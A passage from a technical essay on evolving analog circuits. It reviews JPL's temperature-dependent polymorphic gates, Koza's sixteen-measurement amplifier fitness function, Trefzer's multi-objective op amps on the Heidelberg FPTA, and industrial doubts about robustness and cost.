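JPL went further and selected for circuits that changed their function with temperature. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen evolved a gate that works as an AND at 27 °C and as an OR at 125 °C. The two functions differ only when exactly one input is 1, in which case an AND gate gives a 0 and an OR gate gives a 1. The output for these inputs therefore had to move from 0 volts to the full supply of 3.3 volts as the gate warmed.

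SPICE simulated each candidate at both temperatures and compared it with a different target at each. The fitness function then combined the two results. Each run had a population of 50 and lasted 100 to 200 generations, so 5,000 to 10,000 candidates were enough. Evolution could connect transistors in any arrangement and vary their dimensions.

A second gate used two cells of JPL's reconfigurable transistor array, each with eight transistors and 24 switches. It worked as an AND at 5 °C and as an OR at 90 °C, but less convincingly than the first gate. One of its outputs for two 1s counted as a 1 only because Stoica and colleagues set the threshold halfway between ground and the supply voltage. They thought the first gate had benefited from a freer choice of connections.

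Neither gate had a target output for the temperatures in between. In this range, the output when only one input is 1 generally lies between 0 and 3.3 volts. If that output rose evenly with temperature in the first gate, it would reach the halfway voltage at 76 °C, and the next gate in a digital system might read it as either 0 or 1. A designer making a product would have to choose the temperature at which the gate should change and add simulations around it.

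The first gate was also slow, and the group had not scored speed. They wrote, "If we don't ask for it, evolution will not volunteer a solution." The test also didn't show whether the gate could drive a heavy load, because its output was connected to 10 million ohms, which draws only a third of a microampere at 3.3 volts.

The Stanford and JPL circuits show that evolution can find designs that use temperature or cancel its effects, if the test varies the temperature and the score depends on the result. When the test keeps the temperature constant, whether a circuit works at other temperatures depends on the task and the available parts. The tone discriminator had to measure time without a clock, and the only physical effects it could use for this change with temperature. JPL's manufactured NOR/NAND gate, which evolved under nominal conditions, didn't need to measure time and passed its later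 temperature tests.

Testing at one temperature can't distinguish these cases. Anyone who tested the first gate only at 27 °C would take it for a slow but ordinary AND gate. Stoica and colleagues propose using polymorphic circuits to hide a second function as a watermark or as protection against copying.

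## An amplifier scored on sixteen measurements

Most of the evolved circuits described so far had faults in properties that their fitness functions left out or barely counted. In 2004 John Koza and four colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to measure more. They evolved an amplifier using sixteen measurements per candidate. They reported two runs, and the best amplifier from each missed only one requirement.

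In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues observe that published fitness functions for analog circuits, including their own, rarely had as many as four elements. They scored one amplifier on gain, offset and distortion, the same properties that determined the 96-decibel amplifier's four penalties. For a later one, they added only the area of the finished layout. A commercial circuit's data sheet typically lists a dozen or more requirements.

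The group's eventual goal was to evolve commercial amplifiers such as the LM124, an op amp chip with a gain of 100 decibels. The LM124 has 13 transistors, two resistors, one capacitor and four current sources. The reported runs had an easier target of 40 decibels. An amplifier with that gain amplifies a signal 100 times, a thousandth as much as the LM124 does.

### Sixteen elements and five fixtures

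An op amp has two inputs, called inverting and non-inverting, and amplifies the difference between them. The group used five fixtures to test an op amp, whereas earlier evolutionary work had usually needed one fixture.

| Element of the score | Fixture | Fault that it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gain of 10 dB | 5 | No amplification at all |
| Direction cosine | 5 | An output of the wrong shape |
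| Gain ratio | 5 | The wrong amount of gain for a slow signal |
| Output swing | 5 | An output that clips too early |
| Output swing direction cosine | 5 | Distortion of large outputs |
| Output with different loads | 5 | An output that depends on the load |
| Offset voltage | 4 and 5 | A constant output with no input |
| Open-loop gain (two elements) | 1 and 2 | Too little gain without feedback |
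| Unity-gain bandwidth (two elements) | 1 and 2 | Gain that falls off at too low a frequency |
| Phase margin (two elements) | 1 and 2 | Oscillation under feedback |
| Inversion | 1 and 2 | A circuit that doesn't respond oppositely to its two inputs |
| Bias current | 3 | Inputs that draw too much current |
| Supply current | not stated | Wasted power |

Fixtures 1 and 2 are the same except that the two inputs are swapped, and each measures gain, bandwidth and phase margin once. Both contain a 1-megohm feedback resistor and a 100-farad capacitor, which is impractically large for a real circuit but easy to simulate. This is a common way to measure an amplifier without feedback. The resistor lets the circuit settle at a reasonable operating point, and the capacitor keeps the feedback from following the signal, since with these values the feedback would take about three years to respond.

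The unity-gain bandwidth is the frequency at which the gain has fallen to 1. The target was 900 kilohertz, a little below the 1 megahertz listed for the LM124 in Texas Instruments' data sheet, *LMx24-N, LM2902-N Low-Power, Quad-Operational Amplifiers* (2000). This was probably one of the easier requirements. Stanford's 60-decibel amplifier had a gain-bandwidth product of 79 megahertz, although its score did not include bandwidth.

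The phase margin matters more, because nobody had reported whether the 1997 amplifier would stay stable under strong feedback. An ordinary amplifier with resistive feedback is hardest to keep stable when its whole output feeds back to the input, and the phase margin at unity gain measures stability in that case.

Fixture 3 has no signal source and measures the bias current, the small steady current that flows through the inputs. Even nanoamperes produce a measurable voltage across its second 1-megohm resistor. Fixture 4 also has no signal, and a plain wire replaces the feedback resistor, so any output is offset, which is a separate quantity from bias current.

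### The direction cosine

Fixture 5 computes part of the score inside the simulation, with idealized blocks that subtract, multiply, integrate and take square roots. One result is the direction cosine, which compares the shape of the output with the shape of the input:

cos θ = ∫ d(t)·g(t) dt / ( √∫ d(t)² dt · √∫ g(t)² dt )

Here d is the difference between the two inputs and g is the output. The value is 1 if g is an exact scaled copy of d, 0 if g and d are unrelated, and −1 if g is an upside-down scaled copy of d.

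Suppose that d is 1, 2, −1 and −2 microvolts at four moments. An amplifier with a gain of 100 gives 100, 200, −100 and −200 microvolts. If it clips at 100 microvolts, the output is 100, 100, −100 and −100 instead. The sum of the products is then 100 + 200 + 100 + 200 = 600. The square roots are √10 = 3.16 and √40,000 = 200, and 600 divided by their product is 0.95. Other outputs compare as follows:

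| Output in microvolts | Direction cosine |
|---|---|
| 100, 200, −100, −200 | 1 |
| 3, 6, −3, −6 | 1 |
| 100, 100, −100, −100 | 0.95 |
| 500, 500, 500, 500 | 0 |

The second row gets a full cosine score with a gain of only 3, because the cosine ignores the size of the output. A candidate can therefore earn credit for behaving like an amplifier long before it reaches the required gain. The gain ratio accounts for size by dividing the size of the output by the ideal size.

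The fixture's two input signals are sine waves of 5 and 3 hertz, each of 10 microvolts. Because their frequencies differ, a circuit can't imitate the difference between the inputs by copying one of them. Over a full second the two waves are uncorrelated, so a wire from one input to the output would give a signal with a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, to that difference.

The cosine is not very sensitive to distortion, though. Harmonics are uncorrelated with the original wave, so a total harmonic distortion of h gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + h²). The 96-decibel amplifier's 7.07 percent distortion would lower the cosine only to 0.9975. The effect on selection depends on how steeply the penalty rises as the cosine falls below 1, which Koza and colleagues don't report.

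### How extra measurements favor a wire

Adding elements to the score gives a candidate more ways to score well without amplifying. Koza and colleagues write that if gain, offset and distortion count equally, a plain wire scores very well and almost any single change to it lowers the score. NASA's group had feared the same problem.

In this invented example, each error runs from 0 to 1. The gain error is the gain shortfall in decibels divided by 40, and the offset error is the offset divided by 15 volts. A lower total is better.

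| Candidate | Gain error | Offset error | Distortion | Total | Total with 2 points added below 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| One badly used transistor | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Good amplifier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The good amplifier easily has the best total, but evolution has to reach it through circuits like the one in the second row, which score worse than the wire. Adding supply current and load dependence to the score would increase the wire's lead over those circuits, since a wire uses no supply current and its output hardly changes with the load.

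The last column includes the group's first remedy, a large reward for the first 10 decibels of gain. Ten decibels is a factor of about 3.2, which even a single poorly placed transistor can provide. The reward relies on the designer knowing which property matters most, which is nearly always the case.

The same problem exists in current work. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLIC*, trained a small language model to adjust component sizes in amplifiers with fixed topologies, using simulator results as the reward. They found that simply combining the measurements can favor circuits that use little power because they don't amplify. Their remedy is stricter than Koza's because it gives a candidate without positive gain no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin. Their reward covers four specifications, so short lists of measurements are still in use.

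Multiplying the scores also works. In Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes (2024), in *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms*, each property contributes a factor between 0 and 1. For a property that should be large, such as gain, the factor is

1 − exp(−achieved / (w · desired))

where w is a weight. With w equal to 1 and a desired gain of 100, a wire's gain of 1 gives a factor of 0.01. Its product therefore can't exceed 0.01, however good the other factors are. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues evolved a 40-decibel amplifier this way without any ready-made building blocks, concentrating on gain and distortion first and on the number and size of components later.

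### A common penalty and requirements that stop counting

Koza's group still had to combine volts, amperes, degrees and decibels. For each remaining element, they estimated the worst value likely to occur and scaled the penalty to be 30,000 points at that value. The number is arbitrary, but it is the same for every element, so a terrible offset adds as large a penalty as a terrible phase margin.

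Twelve of the sixteen elements also stop affecting the score once a candidate meets the requirement, much as in NASA's second series of amplifier runs. The main benefit is that the designer doesn't have to decide how much extra bandwidth is worth how much extra offset, because improving either beyond its target doesn't change the score. The three elements that compare waveforms or their sizes continue to count, since even a satisfactory amplifier will have some error in these comparisons.

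The drawback is that circuits get no credit for exceeding the specifications. One that barely passes in the simulated conditions scores as well as one that would also pass on a hot day with a weak battery. Xu and colleagues therefore add a bonus for margin. A circuit that fails any specification scores below 1, and one that meets them all scores between 1 and 1.5, depending on how far it exceeds them.

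The group's other remedies built knowledge of circuits into the search. Each candidate included a four-transistor differential pair, a standard input stage that responds to the difference between two inputs. Evolution had to design only the part that connects the pair's three outputs to the circuit's single output. A severe penalty removed candidates that drew too much current or had no connection to the inputs, the output or the power supplies, and the connection check alone would reject a plain wire.

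The program could also insert useful two-transistor combinations in one step, such as a current mirror, which copies a current from one branch to another. The group proposed gentler changes to existing parts as well. Splitting a resistor into two in series had previously doubled the total resistance. If each new resistor has half the original value, the circuit behaves as before, so later changes can start from a design that still works.

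All this departed from what the group had called its "clean hands" approach, which gave evolution as little human knowledge as possible. Koza and colleagues now wrote that this approach was "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer".

### A run of 120 generations

Koza and colleagues divide a typical run into four phases. The first lasted only through generations 0 and 1. By then, the best candidates had at least 10 decibels of gain and behaved like stable differential amplifiers. The built-in pair presumably accounts for much of this early performance.

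In the second phase, a core topology appeared in generation 17 and lasted for the rest of the run. It connected the differential pair to one more transistor, a resistor, the positive supply and the output. The penalties the group charted were all much smaller in this phase, but none had reached zero yet.

The third phase, from generation 18 to 113, met the individual requirements one after another:

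- Up to generation 29, a current mirror helped reduce the penalties for gain ratio and output swing. According to the group's conference slides, this mirror later disappeared.
- Between generations 30 and 73, a new current source made the output sufficiently independent of the load.
- In generation 104, another current source brought the bias current below its limit.
- In generation 113, a current mirror replaced a single transistor and brought the offset within its limit.

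The last phase reduced the remaining errors until generation 120, when the best circuit met every requirement except the limit on supply current. It drew 30 milliamperes. Koza and colleagues don't give the limit, but the LM124, a chip with four amplifiers, offers a comparison. Texas Instruments gives its typical current as 1.5 milliamperes on a 30-volt supply, which is equal to the plus and minus 15 volts in the group's fixtures. That is 0.375 milliamperes per amplifier, so the evolved amplifier drew 80 times as much current and had a thousandth of the gain.

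The group had penalized supply current and even removed candidates that drew too much of it, but it stayed high, probably because of the worst case they chose. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the current. A circuit drawing 30 milliamperes loses only 90 of the 30,000 points if the worst expected current is 10 amperes, but 9,000 if it is 100 milliamperes. The common penalty puts all the elements on one scale, but someone still has to choose the worst value of each, and a poor choice can make a measurement nearly irrelevant, as happened with offset in the 96-decibel amplifier. Heidelberg's later op amp experiments avoided such weights by keeping the objectives separate.

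A second run supports this explanation. The group used what it considered a more realistic worst case for supply current, and the best circuit met that requirement. This time the bias current was too high, but the failure was much smaller, at 112 nanoamperes instead of less than 80. That would be acceptable in the standard LM124, which has a limit of 150 nanoamperes at 25 °C, but not in the better LM124A, which has a limit of 50.

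The two requirements may conflict. In the slides, Koza and colleagues note that offset, supply current, bias current and the direction cosine are related, and that all get harder to achieve as gain rises. Two runs are too few to show whether meeting one requirement caused the circuit to miss the other. But given that added difficulty, success at 40 decibels is weak evidence that the same would be possible at the LM124's 100.

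### What the sixteen elements omit

The score includes no noise measurement or temperature sweep, and it covers several other properties in the LM124's specifications poorly or not at all. The noise and slew rate values below come from Texas Instruments' product page, and the other values come from the data sheet.

| Property | LM124 | Closest element of the 2004 score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at 1,000 Hz | 35 nV/√Hz | None |
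| Slew rate | 0.5 V per microsecond | Unity-gain bandwidth |
| Common-mode rejection | 85 dB | Direction cosine |
| Power supply rejection | 100 dB | None |
| Offset drift | 7 µV per °C | Offset voltage |
| Operating temperature | −55 to 125 °C | None |

The slew rate is the fastest the output can change. It limits large signals to frequencies well below the bandwidth that an AC analysis gives for small ones. At 0.5 volts per microsecond, a sine wave with a peak of 10 volts becomes distorted above about 8,000 hertz, although the LM124's unity-gain bandwidth is 1 megahertz. Fixture 5 tests the circuit over time, but only with input waves of 3 and 5 hertz.

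Common-mode rejection is how well an amplifier suppresses a voltage that both inputs share. The direction cosine falls only slightly if the shared voltage reaches the output. With a rejection of just 20 decibels, the cosine in fixture 5 would still be 0.9988.

Noise could easily be a problem in the circuit from generation 120. It has a 1.77-megohm resistor, and any resistor of that size generates about 171 nanovolts per square root of hertz at room temperature, nearly five times the LM124's total. How much of this noise reaches the output depends on where the resistor sits in the circuit. Koza and colleagues report no noise analysis, which would have measured this, so the amplifier's noise level is unknown.

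The amplifier's behavior at other temperatures is also unknown. A temperature sweep alone might not have revealed it, because the schematic has five ideal current sources, which in SPICE normally deliver the same current at any temperature and supply voltage. On a chip, each source would need its own transistors, and its current would vary with both. One of the five supplies only 13.7 picoamperes, which is probably too little to be useful.

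The schematic shows no capacitor either, while the LM124 has one. The phase margin must therefore depend on the capacitances inside the simulated transistors. Koza and colleagues don't say which transistor model they used. If it had SPICE's usual default of zero capacitance, the gain would never fall with frequency and there would be no phase margin to measure. The bandwidth target suggests that they used a more realistic model, but a result this sensitive to the model needs to be checked with the manufacturer's model.

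The reported score varied only one of the conditions that normally define corners, the load, and tested it at two values. Koza and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial circuit might have to work from −40 to 105 °C, with the supply voltage 10 percent too high or too low and with components 25 percent off nominal. McConaghy and Gielen write in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that Koza's 2004 work had added corners for environmental conditions and, very roughly, for manufacturing variations. McConaghy had suggested the amplifier problem to the group and may have known of later runs, but the published results don't include any.

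Newer methods directly score circuits at the corners, which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. *PPAAS* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for choosing component sizes, first rewards meeting the targets under nominal conditions and then rewards meeting them at every corner. It also penalizes differences between the corner and nominal results, which favors circuits that perform consistently.

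### The case for industrial use

Koza and colleagues give seven reasons to think that genetic programming could design commercial circuits. All 11 of their full runs on six circuits patented after 2000 had produced a satisfactory solution. Computers were getting faster, and the group's newest machine was 13,900 times as fast as its first. Commercial simulators could be ten times faster than the modified SPICE that the group had used. The other four reasons were ways the method could still be improved. In earlier runs, the group had deliberately left out general knowledge about circuits, knowledge about the particular circuit, and methods suited to the problem, such as subroutines for repeated structures. Many of the basic techniques also dated from 1995 and had not been critically reviewed since.

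They set these against two obstacles, the difficulty of combining many measurements and the effort of testing at corners. The slides add a third, the stray capacitances and other side effects of a physical layout.

The success rate is the weakest of the seven reasons, because the group itself says that earlier fitness functions usually had only a few elements. With sixteen elements, neither reported run met every requirement, even at a modest 40 decibels.

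Faster computers help less than the 13,900-fold gain suggests. Testing a condition at two extremes instead of one nominal value doubles the number of simulations, so testing every combination of temperature, supply voltage, component variation and load takes 16 times as many. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as the group assumed, computers would take six years to become 16 times faster. A simulator ten times faster could test about three of the four conditions this way in the same time.

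The unused knowledge is a better argument, because the runs that used it had working amplifiers by generation 1 and came close to meeting all sixteen requirements. But Koza and colleagues report no comparison runs without the built-in pair, the reward for 10 decibels or the other changes, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

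## Operational amplifiers evolved on a chip with several separate objectives

Koza's group had to guess the worst likely value of each measurement before adding up the penalties. In *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) instead gave every candidate amplifier twelve separate scores. Trefzer used the Heidelberg FPTA, the chip on which Langeheine's group had evolved logic gates, and aimed for reusable circuits that would also work off the chip. The best candidates matched a simple human design on nine of the twelve scores. But the chip could not measure open-loop gain (gain without feedback), and the two amplifiers that Trefzer examined most closely had 10 and 63 times less of it than the human designs.

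### Ranking amplifiers without weights

One amplifier dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. Here are four invented amplifiers, judged for now on gain and offset only:

| Amplifier | Gain | Offset | Supply current |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 dB | 20 mV | 3 mA |
| B | 40 dB | 5 mV | 2 mA |
| C | 50 dB | 30 mV | 1 mA |
| D | 30 dB | 40 mV | 0.5 mA |

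A has more gain and less offset than C and D, so it dominates both. B dominates D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has more gain and B has less offset. Since nothing dominates A or B, they form the first front. Of the remaining two, C dominates D, so C forms the second front and D forms the third. Selection favors the earlier fronts.

The Pareto front consists of those designs, out of all possible ones, in which no property can improve unless another gets worse. The first front of a population is the run's current approximation to it.

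The method needs no weights because it compares gain only with gain and offset only with offset, so measuring offset in microvolts would change no comparison. A weighted sum requires an exchange rate between the two. If the penalty is one point per decibel below 60 plus 0.1 points per millivolt of offset, A gets 2 points and B gets 20.5, so A wins. At 2 points per millivolt, A gets 40 and B gets 30, so B wins. Dominance keeps both, and the designer chooses between them.

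Using separate objectives also changes the ranking of the plain wire that had worried the groups at Stanford and NASA. The wire belongs on the first front because it has almost no distortion, but a bad amplifier with a little gain belongs there too, so the wire survives without displacing the amplifier.

To choose among candidates on the same front, Trefzer adapted the crowding distance from NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective algorithm. The program sorts the front by each objective, measures the gap between a candidate's two neighbors, and adds up the gaps across objectives. It favors isolated candidates, which spreads the population out, and always keeps the best candidate in each objective. The first front can fill at most half of the surviving population, so some weaker candidates also survive.

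The program still combines the objectives into a sum when candidates from the same front compete to become parents. It divides each candidate's scores from five generations earlier by its present scores, adds the twelve ratios, and selects the candidate that has improved most. The ratios have no units, so nobody has to choose conversion factors, but the sum treats all twelve objectives as equally important.

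### When nearly everything is on the first front

Adding supply current as an objective in the example puts all four amplifiers on the first front, because D draws the least current and C draws less than A or B. Ranking by dominance therefore no longer penalizes D, even though it has the lowest gain and the highest offset.

More objectives make this worse. If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two objectives and 1 in 2,048 with twelve. Among 200 such candidates, about 6 would be on the first front with two objectives and at least 190 with twelve. Real measurements are correlated, so the effect on circuits is probably milder.

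The algorithm then has to select mostly by crowding distance, and *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that this can fail on a simple test problem. In one of its experiments, the algorithm has to find 441 best trade-offs among four objectives. With the smallest population tested, it chooses survivors from 3,528 candidates. By a bound restated in *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024), at most 168 of them can have a crowding distance above zero. The rest tie, so the algorithm discards candidates almost at random and loses trade-offs it had already found. This happens because the calculation treats each objective separately, and a candidate can therefore look crowded by others that are far away in the remaining objectives. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) fixes this by calculating the distance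 differently.

Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, in *A Modular Framework for the Evolution of Circuits*, assumed that separate objectives would do better than a single score as the number of objectives grew. The later proofs make that doubtful, but they don't settle it for circuits, because the bound depends on objectives that take only a few different values, and measured voltages rarely tie exactly. In the amplifier runs, the scores stayed widely spread in all twelve objectives. Trefzer counts this as success in keeping the population diverse, but weak selection would produce much the same spread.

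The thesis directly compares summed and separate objectives only for comparators, which are circuits whose output shows which of two inputs is higher. Fifty runs used a summed score and fifty used three separate objectives, with the same population size and number of generations. The best results were about equally good, but the typical run with separate objectives ended with a worse circuit. Trefzer thinks the multi-objective approach converges more slowly and would catch up in a longer run. Without a similar comparison for amplifiers, the conclusion that complex analog circuits make a multi-objective approach "mandatory" goes beyond the evidence.

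### Twelve objectives from five tests

Each of the 100 runs tested about a million candidates in 12 hours, using 81 of the chip's 256 transistor cells. Half the runs used NMOS transistors at the inputs, and the other half used the complementary type, PMOS. The two input transistors were always the same size, and the inputs connected only to these transistors' control terminals. In the earlier gate experiments, evolution had often joined the inputs together, which produced circuits that worked on the chip but failed in simulation.

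Two of the five tests used no feedback. One input was held at each of nine voltages in turn while the other took 100 values from 0 to 5 volts, in random order in one test and as a sweep in the other. The output had to go to 5 volts or 0, depending on which input was higher. The other three connected the output to the inverting input, and the output had to copy the signal. The signals were four sudden steps, a 20-kilohertz sine wave, and sine waves of 5, 50 and 500 kilohertz. A capacitive load varied at random throughout the run.

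For comparison, Trefzer configured the same chip with two simple human designs, one for each input type, and ran the same tests on them. The last two columns give the percentage of evolved circuits, over all final populations, that beat the human design:

| Objective | Test | NMOS | PMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the correct limit | No feedback, random order | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Reaching the correct limit | No feedback, sweep | 4.8 | 3.5 |
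| Offset | No feedback, sweep | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Constancy of offset | No feedback, sweep | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Slew rate | Steps | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Settling time | Steps | 25.7 | 1.4 |
| Error in following steps | Steps | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase shift | 20 kHz sine | 23.6 | 21.1 |
| Error in following a sine | 20 kHz sine | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Loss of amplitude | Three sines | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Harmonic distortion | Three sines | 58.9 | 68.9 |
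| Number of transistors | Count | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Most of the evolved circuits had less distortion than the human design. Trefzer suspects that many of them simply pass the input to the output, as a wire would, which gives low distortion, a small phase shift and quick settling.

A better test is how many objectives a single circuit can satisfy. In 32 of the 50 NMOS runs and 14 of the 50 PMOS runs, at least one circuit beat the human design or came within 10 percent of it in six or more objectives. One run of each type produced a circuit that did so in nine, and none reached ten. This count again weights all twelve objectives equally. The algorithm can run before anyone chooses weights, but someone who wants a single amplifier still has to choose them.

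### Off the chip and into a simulator

An unconnected transistor terminal on the FPTA still touches the chip's switched-off wiring, which can affect the circuit. A simulation of the plain circuit would not include that wiring. Trefzer therefore wrote a mutation procedure that keeps adding or removing connections until no loose ends remain.

From each run, Trefzer took the circuit that matched the human design in the most objectives and repeated the tests in SPICE. One version of the simulation included the average resistance of the chip's switches, typically 330 ohms, and the other used only plain transistors. These are the numbers of circuits, out of 50, whose simulated scores were within 10 percent of the human design's:

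| Objectives matched | NMOS, with switches | NMOS, plain | PMOS, with switches | PMOS, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 23 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| At least 6 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| At least 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the switches, 43 of the 50 circuits of each type did not match the human design in any objective. The rest usually matched it in several, so transfer was close to all or nothing. According to the thesis's more favorable summary, more than half of the selected circuits performed equally well on the chip and in simulation in up to six objectives. This may be a different measure, because a circuit can perform the same in both places and still be worse than the human design.

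The simulations used transistor models for the same 0.6-micrometer process as the FPTA. They show that some amplifiers can work without the chip's wiring, but Trefzer reports no test of an amplifier in another manufacturing process. The same algorithm produced oscillators in six of 100 runs, but none of them worked in simulation.

The amplifier tests included steps and settling, but Trefzer doesn't report how many amplifiers did well on the static tests and badly on these dynamic ones. The comparators evolved with a summed score offer some evidence on this, because their tests on the chip covered only nearly settled outputs. In simulation, about half of the 50 best failed a DC sweep and about three quarters failed a transient analysis, so at least about a quarter had the right settled output but the wrong output over time. Some of these may just have been slow, since the plotted transient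 runs last 350 nanoseconds, while the chip had allowed at least 1.3 microseconds for each reading.

### The missing gain stage

Trefzer then simulated standard amplifier measurements for one good evolved circuit of each type:

| Property | Evolved, NMOS | Evolved, PMOS | Human, NMOS | Human, PMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without feedback | 37 dB | 29 dB | 57 dB | 65 dB |
| Unity-gain bandwidth | 8 MHz | 6 MHz | 77 MHz | 33 MHz |
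| Offset | 40 mV | 80 mV | 28 mV | 20 mV |
| Settling time | 0.4 µs | 0.3 µs | 0.2 µs | 0.2 µs |
| Phase margin | 91° | 92° | 50° | 50° |
| Common-mode rejection | 56 dB | 45 dB | over 50 dB | over 40 dB |
| Output range | 2.2 V | 2.8 V | 4.8 V | 4.8 V |

The evolved amplifiers did worst on gain, bandwidth and output range. The chip had no constant resistors with which to measure gain, so the twelve objectives did not include gain without feedback. They also did not include common-mode rejection, but the results for it were fine.

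The twelve objectives depended on gain, but very little once it passed about 100. At a gain of 37 decibels, a factor of 71, an input change of 70 millivolts would move the output across the full 5 volts. If the 100 input values were evenly spaced, they were 50 millivolts apart, so only one or two readings per curve fell in that 70-millivolt range. Ten times more gain would have changed only those readings.

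Feedback also hid the difference in gain. With full feedback, an amplifier with a gain of 71 reproduces 98.6 percent of its input, and one with a gain of 708 reproduces 99.9 percent. On a 1-volt signal, their outputs differ by about 13 millivolts, less than the 20-millivolt error that Trefzer assumes for the measurement system.

The human designs get much of their gain from a second stage, a simple inverter at the output, which neither evolved circuit has. Trefzer attributes its absence to the lack of a gain objective and also suspects that rewarding a small phase shift discouraged it. The second explanation seems weaker. With full feedback, an amplifier with a 33-megahertz bandwidth lags by only about 0.04 degrees at 20 kilohertz, so a finished two-stage design would lose almost nothing on the phase-shift objective.

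That design is probably harder to reach. An added inverter reverses the output's polarity, so the output goes to the wrong limit in the tests without feedback, and negative feedback becomes positive. Unless the same mutation also swaps the roles of the two inputs, nearly every score gets worse and the parent dominates its offspring.

Both evolved circuits have a differential input stage. Trefzer had supplied the matched pair of input transistors, partly to encourage such a stage, so it is too generous of Trefzer to call the stage a rediscovery made without prior design knowledge. Evolution connected the pair usefully but surrounded it with strange biasing circuits, which set the operating point. In the NMOS amplifier, the bias even depends on the output voltage.

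The thesis contradicts itself on whether these two amplifiers work without the switches. It first presents them as the best in simulations with plain transistors but later says they work correctly only when the simulation includes the switch resistance. It mentions other amplifiers that do well with plain transistors, but Trefzer had not worked out how they operate.

### Tests that the amplifiers did not get

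Trefzer reports no measurements of the amplifiers' noise, supply current or power supply rejection, and no measurements at other temperatures or supply voltages. The design software could have simulated noise, temperature and manufacturing variation. The phase margins do not indicate oscillation, but they cover only the two simulated circuits.

There is also no report of an amplifier running on a second FPTA. Trefzer tried the evolved gates and comparators on two other chips, where the gates worked equally well but the comparators' error rose by roughly 150 to 250 millivolts. Trefzer attributes the difference to the comparators depending more on an exact switching point. An amplifier's offset is the same kind of quantity, so it might also change from chip to chip.

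## The industrial objection, its cost estimate and the use of trusted building blocks

By 2005, genetic programming had produced several circuits good enough to patent, but chip companies did not use it to design topologies. McConaghy and Gielen thought industrial engineers would be very surprised to hear anyone call genetic programming a success. Engineers did use software to size circuits, but they chose the topology themselves, usually an old one or a variation on one.

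The main reason was the cost of a mistake. Engineers turn a netlist into a layout, a drawing of the shapes in each layer of the chip, and the factory uses masks made from the layout to produce those layers. The masks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the finished chip doesn't work, the company has to go back to the netlist, pay for new masks and release its product late. McConaghy and Gielen write that such failures still happened often. An unfamiliar topology makes them more likely.

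### Long, narrow transistors

McConaghy and Gielen call it a "cheat" when a search returns a design with "good measured performances, but which upon inspection is useless". Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. They don't explain how these improved the score, but transistor theory suggests a reason. Making a transistor longer generally raises the highest gain it can provide, and making it narrower reduces its current, so the two changes together improve a score based on gain and power. Lengthening a transistor also makes it slower, which a DC sweep doesn't measure.

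The remedy is to limit the width-to-length ratio. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the next run may produce a different cheat. *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, a patent (McConaghy, 2013), calls plugging such "holes in goals" tedious and points out that it never guarantees a circuit worth fabricating.

By the 2005 definition, a poor circuit isn't necessarily a cheat. The 96-decibel amplifier had a bad offset, but it amplified, and someone could have used it with different feedback resistors. JPL's NAND gate that gave correct outputs only for microseconds is closer to a cheat, because it would fail in any system that sometimes pauses.

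McConaghy and Gielen argue that a search has more opportunity to cheat when it can choose any topology than when it only sizes a known circuit. A sizing program can choose a bad width for an input transistor, but only a free search can disconnect the transistor or remove the capacitor that keeps the amplifier stable. A free search can also reach strange circuits for which SPICE's models are inaccurate. The argument is plausible, but their example concerns dimensions, so the same cheat could occur in a known topology. They also don't report how often each kind of search cheated.

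### What a known topology brings with it

A sizing program that starts from a known topology benefits from design work that its score doesn't measure. Much of that work deals with manufacturing variation. Components from different production runs differ by 10 to 20 percent, but neighboring components on one chip differ by 1 or 2 percent, so engineers make a circuit's performance depend on ratios between neighbors. If a gain stage's load is a resistor that is 15 percent too large, the gain changes by about 15 percent. If the load is a second transistor, the gain depends on the ratio of the two transistors' dimensions, and a change that affects both mostly cancels.

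Matched input pairs work in a similar way. Suppose a production run raises the turn-on voltage of every transistor by 20 millivolts. An amplifier with a single input transistor and a gain of 1,000 responds as if its input had changed by 20 millivolts. This would move the output by 20 volts, but the output sticks at a supply limit. In a matched pair, both transistors shift by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at zero. A simulation with nominal transistors includes no shift in either amplifier, so it doesn't reveal the pair's advantage.

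Engineers also design each transistor to work in a particular operating region, a range of voltages over which it behaves predictably. A sizing program can check that every transistor stays in its region, but it can't do this for an evolved topology because no one has specified the intended regions. Engineers avoid the regions where SPICE's models have known faults, such as abrupt changes at the boundary between two regions. Nothing steers an evolutionary search away from them, and it may even select circuits that score better because of the faults.

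The designer of a known topology has also largely anticipated the layout, including the unwanted capacitances between neighboring wires. Factories have already made and tested the circuit in several generations of technology. A working chip is evidence about everything that affects it, including effects nobody thought to simulate. This evidence applies less well to a new manufacturing process or unusual dimensions, so engineers still have to simulate a known topology after sizing it.

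### Fifteen years or 152

McConaghy and Gielen then estimated how long an evolutionary search would take if it tested every candidate for robustness. They assumed eight corners for temperature, supply voltage and other operating conditions, and ten random samples of manufacturing variation at each corner. One simulation of all the required measurements would take a minute on a 1-gigahertz computer. The search would examine 100 million designs on 1,000 such computers:

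8 × 10 × 1 minute × 100,000,000 / 1,000 = 8,000,000 minutes, or 15.2 years

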